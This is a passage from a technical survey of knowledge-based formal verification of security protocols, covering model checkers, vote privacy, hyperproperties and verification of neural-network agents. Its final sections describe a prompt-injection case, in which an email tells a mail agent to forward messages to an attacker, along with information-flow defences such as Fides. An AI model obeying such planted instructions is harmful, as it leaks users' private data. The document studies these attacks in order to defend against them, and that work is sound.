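G(i has finished → K_i (some agent j in role A has the name that i recorded for A, and j's Na equals i's Na))

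The formula compares j's nonce with the one in i's view, so B must know that its partner holds the same nonce as B, not just that the partner holds some nonce.

In PD2IS, different agents may represent Alice in different sessions, so "Alice knows" can refer to what one of those agents knows or to what follows from all their views combined, which logicians call distributed knowledge. In her 2011 thesis, *Model checking security protocols*, Boureanu also asked whether participants could jointly detect an attack. In Lowe's attack, for example, A records I as its partner and B records A, but A and B hold the same nonces. Neither can see anything wrong alone, but they could if they compared records.

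Boureanu and colleagues generate several formulas for each goal because security researchers disagree about what the goals mean. They also translate "believes" in the same way as "knows", because they take "believes" in CAPSL to mean justified belief. A verdict from MCMAS therefore applies to one reading of a goal, and the user has to decide whether that reading is the right one.

### What the checks found

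The 2009 tests covered protocols from two standard collections. PD2IS generated scenarios with up to three agents in each role, and MCMAS checked them one by one until it found an attack on an atomic goal or ran out of scenarios. For the ISO protocols, each test ran twice, first with unbreakable keys and then with an attacker who could learn them:

| Protocol | Atomic goals attacked | Average time per scenario | Total time |
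|---|---|---|---|
| ISO1PUCCF, keys safe | none | 1 s | 23 s |
| ISO1PUCCF, keys learned | 1 | 1 s | 3 s |
| ISO2PUCCF, keys safe | none | 2 s | 42 s |
| ISO2PUCCF, keys learned | 2 | 2 s | 6 s |
| ISOSK1PU, keys safe | none | 2 s | 46 s |
| ISOSK1PU, keys learned | 1 | 1 s | 2 s |
| ISOSK2PU, keys safe | none | 3 s | 63 s |
| ISOSK2PU, keys learned | 2 | 2 s | 8 s |
| ISOSK3PM, keys safe | none | 4 s | 80 s |
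| ISOSK3PM, keys learned | 4 | 3 s | 13 s |
| Andrew RPC | 2 | 4 s | 60 s |
| Needham-Schroeder public key | 1 | 1 s | 19 s |
| Wide Mouth Frog | 1 | 7 s | 56 s |
| KSL, 1992 description | 1 | 5 s | 55 s |
| KSL, 1996 description | 1 | 10 s | 170 s |

The ISO checks took longest when there was no attack, because MCMAS then had to check every scenario. "None" in the table means no attack with at most three agents per role. Boureanu and colleagues stress that they wanted to test the translation, not discover anything new about these protocols. Other tools could already check atomic goals, so the table mainly shows that a checker built for statements about knowledge can also do this at a reasonable speed.

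Goals with knowledge operators are the reason to use such a checker. Boureanu and colleagues report two of these for the Needham-Schroeder protocol, in a scenario with a corrupt insider and one without. A corrupt insider here means that the attacker starts with the private key of someone whom the others trust:

| Corrupt insider? | B knows that A holds Na | A knows that B knows that A holds Na |
|---|---|---|
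| No | true | true |
| Yes | false | false |

The goals can fail if the attacker has Greg's private key. The attacker can then complete a whole session with B as Greg, leaving B with a nonce from "Greg" that no honest agent for Greg holds.

Lowe's attack on its own would not refute "A holds Na", because A created Na and still has it. B is mistaken about whom A was talking to. Proving that each party knows the other holds the right nonce therefore does not rule out the attack. To rule it out, a designer has to require that A and B agree on each other's identity, or that the intruder does not have Nb.

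Adding a level of knowledge can also make a true goal false. In ISO1PUCCF, B knows that A holds the value, but A does not know that B knows this, because A sends the protocol's only message and receives no reply. Ramanujam and Suresh note more generally that further rounds of communication are a way to reach higher levels of knowledge.

### Ciphertexts an agent cannot open

K handles encryption poorly, as the encrypted vote shows. Suppose the attacker intercepts the vote but lacks the key k. The natural way to model this is to record the message as {yes}k in one run and {no}k in another. These are different expressions, so the attacker's local state differs between the runs. By definition, K_I (vote = yes) is then true in the first run, so the attacker counts as knowing how A voted even though it cannot read the vote.

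The two ciphertexts have to count as the same for an agent who cannot decrypt either. So a modeller must specify both what data an agent has and what it can do with that data. The same issue would arise for a neural network, since the network may not be able to use a fact that an outsider can extract from its internal state.

PD2IS avoids the problem by restricting which protocols it handles and which agents have knowledge. Honest agents' views record values they have read from messages, and the protocols let receivers decrypt each message as soon as it arrives. The CAPSL goals apply K only to honest participants and express the attacker's ignorance as not possessing a value.

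Cohen and Dam gave a more general solution in 2007. Their semantics compares an agent's states under renamings of messages that respect everything the agent can do with its keys. Swapping {yes}k and {no}k is a valid renaming for the attacker but not for B, who has k. The attacker knows a statement about the intercepted message only if the statement stays true under every valid renaming. So the attacker can know that A sent the message but, if A could have voted either way, cannot know that it contains yes.

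In *Automatic Verification of Epistemic Specifications under Convergent Equational Theories*, Boureanu, Jones and Lomuscio (2012) wanted a method that would also cover digital signatures and commitments, which voting protocols use. They describe cryptographic operations with equations. For example, decrypting {m}k with k gives m. The equations must be convergent, meaning that simplifying an expression with them always ends, and always in the same final form.

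They then define rewriting knowledge. Two local states are indistinguishable if the agent has reached the same final forms in both, and the agent knows φ if φ is true in all states that it cannot distinguish in this sense. Their example is an agent that works out whether 3 ≤ 2 by reducing it to 2 ≤ 1, then to 1 ≤ 0 and then to "false". The first three stages are indistinguishable because the agent has no result in any of them, but the agent can distinguish them from the last stage, where it has reached "false". Rewriting knowledge therefore depends on what an agent has worked out, whereas K also includes everything it could work out.

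This relation takes a lot of computation, so they introduced a version that takes less, called empirical knowledge. Each agent gets a list of yes-or-no tests on its local state, and two states are indistinguishable if every test gives the same answer in both. Suppose an agent has the number 9 and receives either 8 or 5. The test "is my number at most the other one?" gives "no" in both cases, so it does not separate them. The test "do the numbers differ by exactly one?" separates them because it gives "yes" for 8 and "no" for 5.

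If the list of tests omits one that a real attacker could perform, the modelled attacker knows too little, and the check may pass even when a real attacker could learn the secret. Boureanu and colleagues prove that empirical and rewriting knowledge coincide if the equations are convergent, the number of sessions is limited and the tests record every final form. The compiler can generate this list of tests.

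Boureanu and colleagues tried the method on FOO'92, a voting protocol that Fujioka, Okamoto and Ohta published in 1992. Vote privacy requires that the attacker always consider it possible that a voter voted differently. A stronger requirement is that the attacker also consider it possible that two voters swapped votes. The models leave out unanimous elections, because their results alone reveal everyone's vote. Both requirements held, but there was a run in which a voter who hands over a receipt lets the attacker link her to her vote, so the protocol does not prevent vote selling. Other researchers had found the same by different methods. Each model had about 6.7 × 10^11 reachable states and took 18 to 20 hours to check.

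### When proofs about ideal channels survive encryption

A model can also leave out ciphertexts by assuming ideal private channels, which reveal nothing to outsiders. Chaum's coin tosses rely on such a channel, since two cryptographers toss each coin behind a menu. A real system has to replace the menu with encryption, which lets everyone see the ciphertext. In *Preservation of Epistemic Properties in Security Protocol Implementations*, van der Meyden and Wilke asked when a proof about the ideal protocol still applies to the encrypted implementation.

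They replace every private message with three steps. The sender encrypts the message with a key that it already shares with the receiver, broadcasts the ciphertext, and the receiver decrypts it. Each message needs a new key, which the two parties exchange privately before the protocol starts. The theorem is that every formula about the ideal protocol's variables has the same truth value after this replacement, if one of two conditions holds:

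| Formulas | Condition on the encryption |
|---|---|
| about knowledge only | for every message m, key k and other message m′, some key k′ encrypts m′ to the same ciphertext that k produces from m |
| about knowledge and probability | a random key is just as likely to turn m′ into that ciphertext as it is to turn m into it (Shannon's perfect secrecy) |

Suppose cryptographer 0 tosses the coin c01 at the dinner alone and has to tell cryptographer 1 the result. They share a secret bit k, and cryptographer 0 broadcasts e = c01 ⊕ k. Someone who hears e but doesn't know k cannot rule out either result, because k = e would mean heads and k = 1 ⊕ e would mean tails. If k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both results also remain as likely as before. If k is 0 nine times in ten, e usually matches the coin. As with a biased coin, formulas in K and P then still hold, but formulas about probability may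 fail.

The proof maps each run of the real protocol to an ideal run by deleting the keys and ciphertexts. The rest of the proof has the same structure as Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden's argument for replacing the coins with a trusted party.

Most everyday encryption meets neither condition. Different messages need different keys to produce the same ciphertext, because decrypting it with a given key yields only one message. There must be at least as many keys as messages, so a 128-bit key cannot securely encrypt a longer message in this sense. Van der Meyden and Wilke's theorem covers one-time pads, where the key is as long as the message.

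The theorem also covers only passive adversaries, who read everything but cannot block or forge messages. It therefore extends Chaum's proof to encrypted broadcasts that an eavesdropper can hear, but does not cover attacks like Lowe's, in which the intruder takes part in the protocol. Van der Meyden and Wilke acknowledge both limits and point to other research on active attackers, which deals mainly with secrecy rather than the full range of knowledge formulas.

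### From a few sessions to any number

PD2IS found Lowe's attack with at most three agents per role, but finding no attack in such a small model does not guarantee that a protocol is safe. An attacker might need a fourth session to collect one more message. Boureanu and colleagues cite Lowe's experience that if an attack exists, it usually shows up with only a few participants. That experience is useful evidence for choosing a limit, but it doesn't prove that a protocol has no attacks beyond that limit.

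No program can settle the question for every protocol. As Ramanujam and Suresh explain, checking even very simple formulas is undecidable if runs can contain unlimited numbers of nonces or messages of unlimited length. They prove that checking becomes decidable, even for formulas with K, once the number of nonces and the length of messages are both limited, although a protocol still has infinitely many runs under these limits. Their procedure searches a structure that can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the protocol, the formula and the set of nonces and keys, so it can be slow.

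Ramanujam and Suresh can relax the limit on message length for protocols that label each kind of encrypted message with its own tag. Without tags, an attacker may pass off one kind of message as another, for example by sending a long encrypted message where the receiver expects a nonce. They show that with tags, the attacker learns nothing from such substitutions that it could not learn otherwise. With unlimited nonces, secrecy is decidable for some restricted kinds of protocol, but they leave open whether this extends to their full logic with K.

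Even a proof with no limit on sessions would depend on the models' assumption that nobody guesses a nonce. A real attacker could guess one with a tiny probability, so Ramanujam and Suresh read "A knows that φ" in these models as "A knows that φ is very probably true".

In 2016, Boureanu, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Security Properties in Unbounded Multiagent Systems*, identified a class of protocols and formulas for which checking a small model is enough, whatever the number of sessions. They require that:

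- receivers can decrypt every message completely as soon as it arrives;
- all agents in the same role follow the same template, and differ only in their names, keys and nonces;
- the formula states that something is true at all times, for every choice of agents in each role.

For these, they calculate a cut-off, which is a number of agents for each role. If a formula is true in a system of that size, it is also true in every larger one. The cut-off for each role is one more than the number of its agents that the formula mentions. The extra agent stands in for all the others that a larger system might contain. In the argument for the cut-off, the attacker has this agent's secrets from the start, which covers anything the attacker could have learned from the other sessions.

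For the Needham-Schroeder protocol, the cut-off is two agents in each role. The new checker, MCMAS-S, found a counterexample to authentication that matches Lowe's attack, and a similar but longer counterexample to secrecy. It also verified Lowe's strengthened version of the Andrew protocol with the same cut-off, so this result holds for any number of sessions. The checks took about five seconds on an ordinary PC.

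The secrecy formula, as printed, requires that the intruder not know that A and B hold the same value of Na. This differs from requiring that the intruder not possess Na, so the meaning of the verdict depends on the formula used. The printed proof of the cut-off also leaves a gap. The truth of a formula with K depends on which states an agent can distinguish, but the brief proof matches individual runs of small and large systems without showing why the matching preserves these distinctions.

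The requirement that receivers can decrypt every message as soon as it arrives excludes many voting protocols, where participants often cannot decrypt a message until the end. ProVerif and Tamarin, two widely used tools that can also handle unlimited sessions, do not use the K operator.

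## 2009 to 2026: verifying secrecy without knowledge operators

Since 2009, many of the best-known analyses of deployed protocols have come from tools that have no knowledge operator (K), especially ProVerif and Tamarin. Many security goals, such as the secrecy of a key, don't need one because a single run is enough to violate them. Vote privacy and anonymity do require comparing runs, so the tools check that the attacker cannot tell two versions of a protocol apart. This check uses the same idea of indistinguishable runs as epistemic logic.

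### Swapping two votes

Suppose Alice and Bob each vote 0 or 1, and let V(a, b) be the protocol in which Alice votes a and Bob votes b. Votes are private if the attacker cannot distinguish V(0, 1) from V(1, 0). Both produce the same published count, so the count doesn't help the attacker tell them apart. The attacker could distinguish V(0, 1) from V(0, 0) by the count alone.

*Epistemic Logic for the Applied Pi Calculus* (Chadha, Delaune and Kremer, 2009) compares this requirement with one written using the knowledge operator K. The applied pi calculus is a notation for processes that exchange messages, and it uses equations such as dec(enc(x, k), k) = x to describe cryptography.

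The attacker can test the messages it has collected by doing two computations on them and checking whether the results are equal. Two collections of messages are statically equivalent if every such test gives the same answer for both. Suppose the attacker intercepts x1, which is either enc(0, k) or enc(1, k). Without k, no test can tell the two cases apart. If the attacker also obtains k, it can test whether dec(x1, k) = 0.

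Two runs look alike if the attacker acts in the same way in both and its messages are statically equivalent after every step. V(0, 1) and V(1, 0) are trace equivalent if every run of each has a look-alike in the other. At the dinner, we paired runs by turning over the hidden coin. Here the attacker can also interfere, so we need a look-alike for every way it might do so.

### The same requirement as a formula about knowledge

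The version with K requires that the attacker learn a vote only when the election is unanimous:

K(Alice voted v) → Bob voted v
K(Bob voted v) → Alice voted v

Chadha and colleagues prove that these formulas hold whenever V(0, 1) and V(1, 0) are trace equivalent. If Alice voted 0 and Bob voted 1, trace equivalence means that some run with the votes swapped looks the same to the attacker, so the attacker knows neither vote.

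The converse can fail if the protocol breaks down before it publishes a result. Suppose the server then sends one of two error codes. Code 1 is possible unless Alice voted 1 and Bob voted 0, and code 2 is possible unless Alice voted 0 and Bob voted 1:

| Alice's vote | Bob's vote | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

Three rows remain whichever code the attacker sees, and in those rows each voter could have voted either way, so both K formulas are true. But V(0, 1) can only produce code 1 and V(1, 0) can only produce code 2, so the two processes are not trace equivalent.

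Chadha and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring every run that does not reveal the result to have a look-alike for each combination of votes. Under this condition, the two definitions agree. We could also strengthen the formula, as the study of FOO'92 did, by requiring the attacker to consider it possible that the two voters swapped votes. The error codes violate that formula, so the gap comes from the formula we chose, not from K itself.

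Earlier work on vote privacy used a stricter comparison, bisimilarity, in which two processes must match step by step, including in choices the attacker cannot see. Suppose one server decides which error code to send before it accepts a ballot, and another decides afterwards. Anything the attacker sees from one server could also come from the other, but the servers are not bisimilar. Chadha and colleagues conclude that trace equivalence fits vote privacy better, although bisimilarity is easier to prove and had better tool support.

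Processes can also be equivalent without satisfying the same formulas. For example, one process might send the attacker a random number n, and another only a hash of n, from which nobody can recover n. Both messages look like random strings, and the two processes are bisimilar. But only the second process gives the attacker the hash of a value it doesn't have. A proof of equivalence therefore doesn't settle every formula in Chadha and colleagues' logic. *Trace Equivalence and Epistemic Logic to Express Security Properties* (2019) develops another epistemic logic for the applied pi calculus, designed to correspond to trace equivalence.

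### Deployed protocols

In *A Symbolic Analysis of Privacy for TLS 1.3 with Encrypted Client Hello* (2022), Bhargavan, Cheval and Wood used ProVerif to study an extension to TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The extension hides which website a user is contacting. Early drafts were open to attack, but the researchers proved privacy for the later design as an equivalence between connections that differ in the hidden information.

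Basin, Dreier and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication*, used Tamarin to check how phones and 5G networks authenticate each other, and found that some of the standard's goals held only under assumptions it did not state. They also described how an active attacker can trace a phone by replaying an old authentication message. The phone that first received the message answers with a different error from any other phone. Equivalence is well suited to finding this kind of leak, because the error reveals no secret string.

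In *A Formal Analysis of Apple's iMessage PQ3 Protocol*, Linker, Sasse and Basin (2025) used Tamarin to prove secrecy and authentication without comparing runs. PQ3 is a messaging protocol designed to resist quantum computers.

ProVerif and Tamarin can prove such results for any number of sessions, but they may run forever or need human guidance. Their tests for equivalence are also stricter than trace equivalence, so they can reject a protocol that is private. DeepSec, which Cheval, Kremer and Rakotonirina presented in 2018, decides trace equivalence exactly for a wide range of cryptographic operations, but only for a limited number of sessions.

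Tools that check statements about knowledge have mostly handled textbook protocols with a few participants. The cut-off method covers any number of sessions but excludes many voting protocols. The equivalence tools are therefore clearly ahead on real protocols, though part of their lead comes from years of work on cryptography and unlimited sessions, which has little to do with how the requirement is written.

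Another approach, alpha-beta privacy, avoids having to choose two processes to compare. It separates what a protocol reveals on purpose, such as an election result, from what the attacker can observe. Privacy holds if the observations never let the attacker rule out anything that the deliberately revealed information leaves open. *A Logical Approach for Automated Reasoning about Privacy in Security Protocols* (2024), by Fernet, Mödersheim and Viganò, gives a procedure for deciding whether privacy holds for a bounded number of steps.

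### When two ciphertexts look the same

A logic of knowledge needs a rule for when an agent's messages look the same, and there are several candidates. Wang compares four. The table applies them to an attacker who intercepts encrypted votes but lacks the key k, where encrypting the same vote twice gives the same ciphertext:

| Two collections look the same if … | {yes}k and {no}k | {yes}k, {no}k and {yes}k, {yes}k |
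|---|---|---|
| the attacker can derive the same messages from both | different | different |
| the parts the attacker can read have the same pattern | same | same |
| every equality test gives the same answer (static equivalence) | same | different |
| a renaming that respects the attacker's abilities maps one to the other | same | different |

The first rule gives the attacker too much power, as we saw with the encrypted vote, and the second gives it too little. An attacker who receives two identical ciphertexts can see that the two votes are the same, but the second rule replaces both ciphertexts with the same blank whether or not they match. A check based on this rule could approve a protocol that reveals whether two people voted alike.

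The last two rules give the right answers here. *A Complete Axiomatization of Knowledge and Cryptography*, by Cohen and Dam, proves that these two rules coincide under a mild condition on how many messages the attacker cannot derive. The renaming rule came from a semantics for K, and static equivalence came from the applied pi calculus, so the two traditions arrived at the same account of what an attacker can distinguish. ProVerif has this account built in, whereas anyone writing an epistemic model has to choose it.

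Dynamic epistemic logic, the basis of SMCDEL, has more trouble with encryption. In its standard form, an event that leaves an agent unable to distinguish two situations anywhere in the model cannot help her distinguish any two situations she previously confused. But when an attacker who holds an encrypted vote receives a key, k, it can tell "yes" from "no" if k is the right key, and otherwise it still can't. Receiving k therefore has to separate some pairs of situations and not others. Wang notes that a modeller can split this event into one for each case, but may then need infinitely many.

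### Can ordinary temporal logic do the job?

Wang also asks whether K lets us state requirements that we could not state without it. Most successful methods describe protocols purely in terms of time, so perhaps a temporal formula could replace each formula that contains K.

In one sense, any temporal logic that allows labelled arrows can express the knowledge operator K. We draw an extra arrow labelled i between any two moments that agent i cannot distinguish, and read "agent i knows φ" as "φ is true after every arrow labelled i". But this only moves knowledge from the formula into the model, which may become exponentially larger.

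It is more informative to remove the extra arrows and ask whether a formula about the runs alone can recover what K expressed. Wang considers the requirement that an observer never become sure whether p is true:

at every later moment, ¬K p ∧ ¬K ¬p

If agents always know how much time has passed, no formula of the modal μ-calculus, a very expressive temporal logic, is equivalent to the statement that an observer remains unsure whether p is true. Consider an observer who sees nothing except the clock. If at every time p is true in some runs and false in others, she remains unsure. To check this, we have to compare different runs at the same time, and the μ-calculus cannot express that two moments in separate branches are equally far from the start. It remained open whether a similar result holds for agents who do not know the time.

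This result is a mathematical reason to go beyond ordinary temporal logic for secrecy. It doesn't show that we need the knowledge operator K in particular, because any language that can compare runs might be enough.

### Hyperproperties

A hyperproperty is a property of a set of runs rather than of each run separately. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over runs to linear temporal logic (LTL), the usual language for what happens along a run. At the dinner, the requirement that cryptographer 0 must not learn that 1 paid becomes

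∀x ∃y (p1[x] → p2[y] ∧ G(o[x] ↔ o[y]))

Here x and y are runs, p1[x] means that cryptographer 1 paid in run x, and o stands for everything cryptographer 0 observes. So for every run in which cryptographer 1 paid, there must be a run in which cryptographer 2 paid and cryptographer 0 observes the same things throughout. This formula has a variable for the second run, which P_0 p2 leaves implicit.

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* contains a theorem that HyperLTL can express every formula of LTL with K, for agents with perfect recall. In the same year, Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, proved that each language can express properties the other cannot. They explain that K is expressible only under an extended semantics, in which choosing a run can also mean choosing values for extra variables.

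Their example again concerns an observer who sees only the clock. The requirement is that at some later time she knows that p is false, which means that there is a single time at which p is false in every run. In HyperLTL, we have to choose the runs before the time, so the formula could be satisfied by a different time for each choice of runs. HyperCTL*, a larger language, lets us choose more runs later, but only runs with the same past as the current one. K covers every run that looks the same to the observer, even those with a different past.

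K is also limited, because it cannot follow two runs at once. For example, HyperLTL can require that two runs exist that differ at some moment and agree about p at every later moment. LTL with K cannot express this, and neither can the richer branching-time language that Bozzelli and colleagues studied.

They then combined the two languages by adding operators for the past and a quantifier over all runs. These additions can express "agent a knows φ" as "φ is true now in every run whose observations have matched the current run's so far." *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* (2021) later showed that HyperQPTL, which lets formulas quantify over extra variables, can also emulate the knowledge operator K. Common knowledge, where everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, requires a still more expressive logic. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) expresses it by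 quantifying over sets of runs.

Giving up K does not make checking easier in the worst case. For both HyperLTL and LTL with K under perfect recall, the worst-case complexity is non-elementary, meaning it eventually exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials. Wang's survey suggests that restricting the formulas helps more. For CTL, a simpler branching-time logic, checking is PSPACE-complete when formulas can contain K but not one K inside another, which is far more manageable. With common knowledge and no restrictions, checking becomes undecidable.

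### Knowledge about knowledge

Nested knowledge is the best reason to keep the knowledge operator. "A knows that B knows that A holds Na" is a reasonable goal for authentication, and it is a short formula when written with the operator. A comparison between two processes describes only what one observer, usually the attacker, can distinguish. To express the nested goal this way, we would have to compare runs from B's point of view inside a comparison from A's.

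The applied pi calculus makes this difficult because its processes track only the attacker's messages. Chadha and colleagues therefore use a single knowledge operator, K, for the attacker. *A Spatial-Epistemic Logic for Reasoning about Security Protocols* (2011) extends a variant of the calculus so that formulas can refer to several agents, honest or not, and includes a proof-of-concept model checker.

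Requirements written with K are also easier to read. "The attacker never knows how Alice voted" is easy to compare with its formula, and the requirement stays the same if the protocol changes. With equivalence, the analyst must choose which two processes represent the secret. The swap is a natural choice for vote privacy, but somebody had to notice that if only Alice's vote changed, the equivalence would fail for every election with a published count. The formula needs the same care, as the exception for unanimous votes shows, so its advantage is only that mistakes are easier to see.

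Nested knowledge is also difficult to model. Wang gives an example in which agent i has a public key, agent j doesn't, and i is unsure whether j knows that i has it. If a local state lists only the keys an agent holds, j's local state is empty in both cases that i considers possible. By definition, j knows the same things in both, so the model cannot represent i's uncertainty. The modeller has to add something to j's local state, such as a record of what j has heard about i.

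### From models to program code

These methods all check a model written by hand or generated from a description. Other research applies K to program code. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) used K to define several conditions on programs, including gradual release, under which an observer learns about a secret only when the program deliberately releases information. Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic then built *ENCOVER*, a tool that explores the paths through a Java program and uses a solver to check whether its outputs reveal more than they should.

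In 2017 Gorogiannis, Raimondi and Boureanu reduced questions about knowledge to queries for an SMT solver. Such a solver takes a formula about numbers and other data, and looks for values that make it true. Suppose a program has a secret number h from 0 to 9 and executes x := h mod 2. Agent a knows the program and sees x, but not h. After the program has run, the possible states satisfy

R: 0 ≤ h ≤ 9 ∧ x = h mod 2

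We can then evaluate K as MCK does at the dinner, by checking every value of the hidden variable that fits R:

K_a(h is even) = ∀h (R → h mod 2 = 0)
K_a(h = 4) = ∀h (R → h = 4)

If x is 0, the first formula is true. For the second, we ask the solver for an h that satisfies R but is not 4. It can return 2, so agent a does not know that h is 4. The solver can also handle integers with no upper limit, for which a BDD would need infinitely many variables.

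The 2017 method could check what an agent knows after a program has run, but not what she knows beforehand about its outcome. *Automatically Verifying Expressive Epistemic Properties of Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit. Its translation processes the program one instruction at a time and keeps a formula like R for the states that are possible so far. An assignment changes this formula, a test adds a condition to it, and each K becomes a "for all" over the variables the agent cannot see. The method covers only programs without loops, and one agent's K cannot appear inside another's.

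Random choices need careful modelling in this logic, because "give x an arbitrary value" is shorthand for checking x := 0, x := 1 and so on separately. Within each check, x has the same value in every possible state, so every agent knows x, even an agent who cannot see it. If we modelled the coin tosses at the dinner this way, everyone would know the result of every toss. The coins therefore have to be hidden variables whose values are already undetermined when the program starts.

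A parallel project deals with this directly. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) includes an instruction that creates a variable whose value can differ between possible states. Agents have perfect recall because every assignment saves the old value in a new variable. The logic also allows nested knowledge and programs whose tests mention knowledge, like the rule for sending in an anonymous broadcast. *An SMT-based Approach to the Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account.

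The benchmarks are still small. Both projects checked the dining cryptographers protocol, and the second also solved the "Cheryl's birthday" puzzle, in which two people, one told the month and the other the day, work out a date from what each says about the other's ignorance. According to the 2022 paper, the 2017 method was faster than the knowledge checkers of its time, and the later work reports competitive results. But neither example has encryption or an attacker who alters messages, so these results don't show how the methods compare with ProVerif and Tamarin.

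Belardinelli and colleagues also state their assumption that agents know which runs are possible. In their logic, this means that every agent knows the text of the program. This is the cautious assumption for a published protocol, since an attacker can read the specification.

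## 2019 to 2026: secrecy checks on systems built around neural networks

A neural network can make an agent's decisions while people still design what the agent observes and remembers and which channels it can use. Some researchers have verified such systems by encoding the whole network as equations and inequalities. Others treat the network as a black box and prove that secrets stay secret whatever it outputs.

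### Encoding the network

Lomuscio, who had helped develop MCMAS, also worked on the first approach. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, modelled an environment with one agent, controlled by a recurrent neural network. The environment has a set of states, a function that turns each state into an observation, and a rule that gives the next state after each action. At each step the network receives an observation x_t and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state:

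h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + V x_t)

W and V are trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network computes the agent's action from the hidden state. An earlier paper, *Reachability analysis for neural agent-environment systems*, covered networks without memory.

The properties they check describe the environment within a fixed number of steps. For a cart on a track, one such property is that after five steps the cart is at most 10 units from the start. The program makes a copy of the network for each step, so that the memory becomes a series of ordinary layers, and then describes every neuron with inequalities. For y = ReLU(z), where z lies between −B and B, we can use

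y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Bδ, y ≤ z + B(1 − δ)

where δ is 0 or 1. Setting δ to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. A solver then looks for a starting position, and values for all the neurons, that put the cart more than 10 units away after five steps. If it finds none, the property holds for every starting position.

This limits the size of the network. Every hidden neuron needs its own δ at every step, so 100 hidden neurons over ten steps need 1,000. The earliest attempt to verify networks, in 2010, reached about 20 neurons, according to Akintunde and colleagues. Hosseini and Lomuscio's *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* introduced a more efficient encoding and a method for verifying some properties without a time limit. But Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti's *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) reports that this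 encoding still often led to problems too hard to solve. Their new method first calculates a range for each neuron's values, which settles some of the δs in advance, and is up to ten times faster. It handles several agents and all of linear temporal logic, although they prove that no algorithm can decide every property without a time limit. They tested it on standard control tasks and games, which need far smaller networks than a language model with billions of weights.

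None of this work uses the knowledge operator K. Hosseini and colleagues say they are not interested in reasoning about the agents' hidden states, though their logic could easily include them, in statements such as "the third hidden number is above 2". A statement about knowledge would also have to compare runs, and someone would have to choose the local state. An agent that saw 1 and then 2 knows which came first if it has perfect recall, but not if its local state is a hidden state that only adds up the observations.

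### Labels on data

A language-model agent is a program that sends a conversation to a language model and carries out the actions specified in its replies, such as reading a file or sending an email. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a user who asks an agent to summarize her recent emails and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in her mailbox to an attacker, and the model may follow it.

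Information-flow control restricts what the surrounding program does with the model's replies. *APPA* (2026), one such design, assumes that the model may propose any action, much as the Dolev-Yao model assumes that an attacker may send any message it can construct.

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data. A confidentiality label lists who may read it, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions on every piece. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

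Before the agent uses a tool, Fides checks the labels against a policy. The confidentiality rule permits a message only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data, so the agent could send the combined text to C but not to a group containing A and C. Another rule permits actions with serious consequences, such as payments, only if no untrusted data influenced them.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's reply, so the reply gets the combined labels of everything in the conversation. Once the conversation includes one private document, every later reply is labeled private. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case as "label explosion", where all data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

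Fides reduces this problem by storing restricted data in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. To get information from the text, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and it can limit the answer to yes or no. A policy may then classify one bit of untrusted information as harmless. Other systems use a language model to judge where information has flowed, but the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) credits the variable-based systems with a deterministic guarantee.

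That guarantee depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely. A person has to get the labels right, as with the list of observations in a protocol model.

### A private file and a public channel

Suppose an agent can read a private file containing a salary, read a public web page, and post to a public channel. The program around the model keeps two conversations. The public conversation contains the web page and the model's earlier replies in that conversation. The private conversation can also contain the file. The program follows three rules:

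- A reply is private if its conversation contains anything private.
- Anything that a private reply influences is also private, including the decision whether to post.
- The program posts public text when a public reply asks it to, and silently drops any request from the private conversation to post.

The two conversations run on a fixed timetable, so the private one cannot delay the public one. Let o be an observer who sees the web page and the channel, and assume that any salary could occur with any web page. The secrecy requirement, for every possible salary v, is

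G P_o(file = v)

In other words, o never rules out any salary.

To prove it, we take any run in which the salary is 50,000 and change the salary to 70,000, keeping the web page and the model's random choices the same. The public conversation starts with the same text in both runs, so the model gives the same reply, whatever that reply is. The next public message is therefore the same, and so on. The private conversation may differ, but nothing from it reaches the channel. The observer therefore sees the same posts at the same times and considers 70,000 possible. We used the same method at the dinner, where we turned over the coin that cryptographer 0 couldn't see instead of changing the contents of a file.

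The proof also covers prompt injection. If o edits the web page in response to the posts, o makes the same edits in both runs because the posts are the same.

We assumed only that each reply depends on the conversation and on random choices independent of the file, so we did not need to look inside the network. The argument would fail if somebody had trained the model on the file, or if the model had a memory that both conversations shared. If the assumption holds, each sequence of posts also has the same probability whatever the salary is, so the posts do not change the probability that o gives to any salary.

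The program satisfies the formula for every model we could choose. To check this, we fix each model first, assume that o knows how it behaves, and evaluate the formula in the system that contains it. Suppose the program also posted replies from the private conversation, and we instead modelled each reply as a free choice, as van der Meyden did with coin tosses. After the post "70,000", o would still consider 50,000 possible, because the model could have written anything. The check would pass, even though a real model that copies the file would reveal the salary.

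### A leak through a skipped instruction

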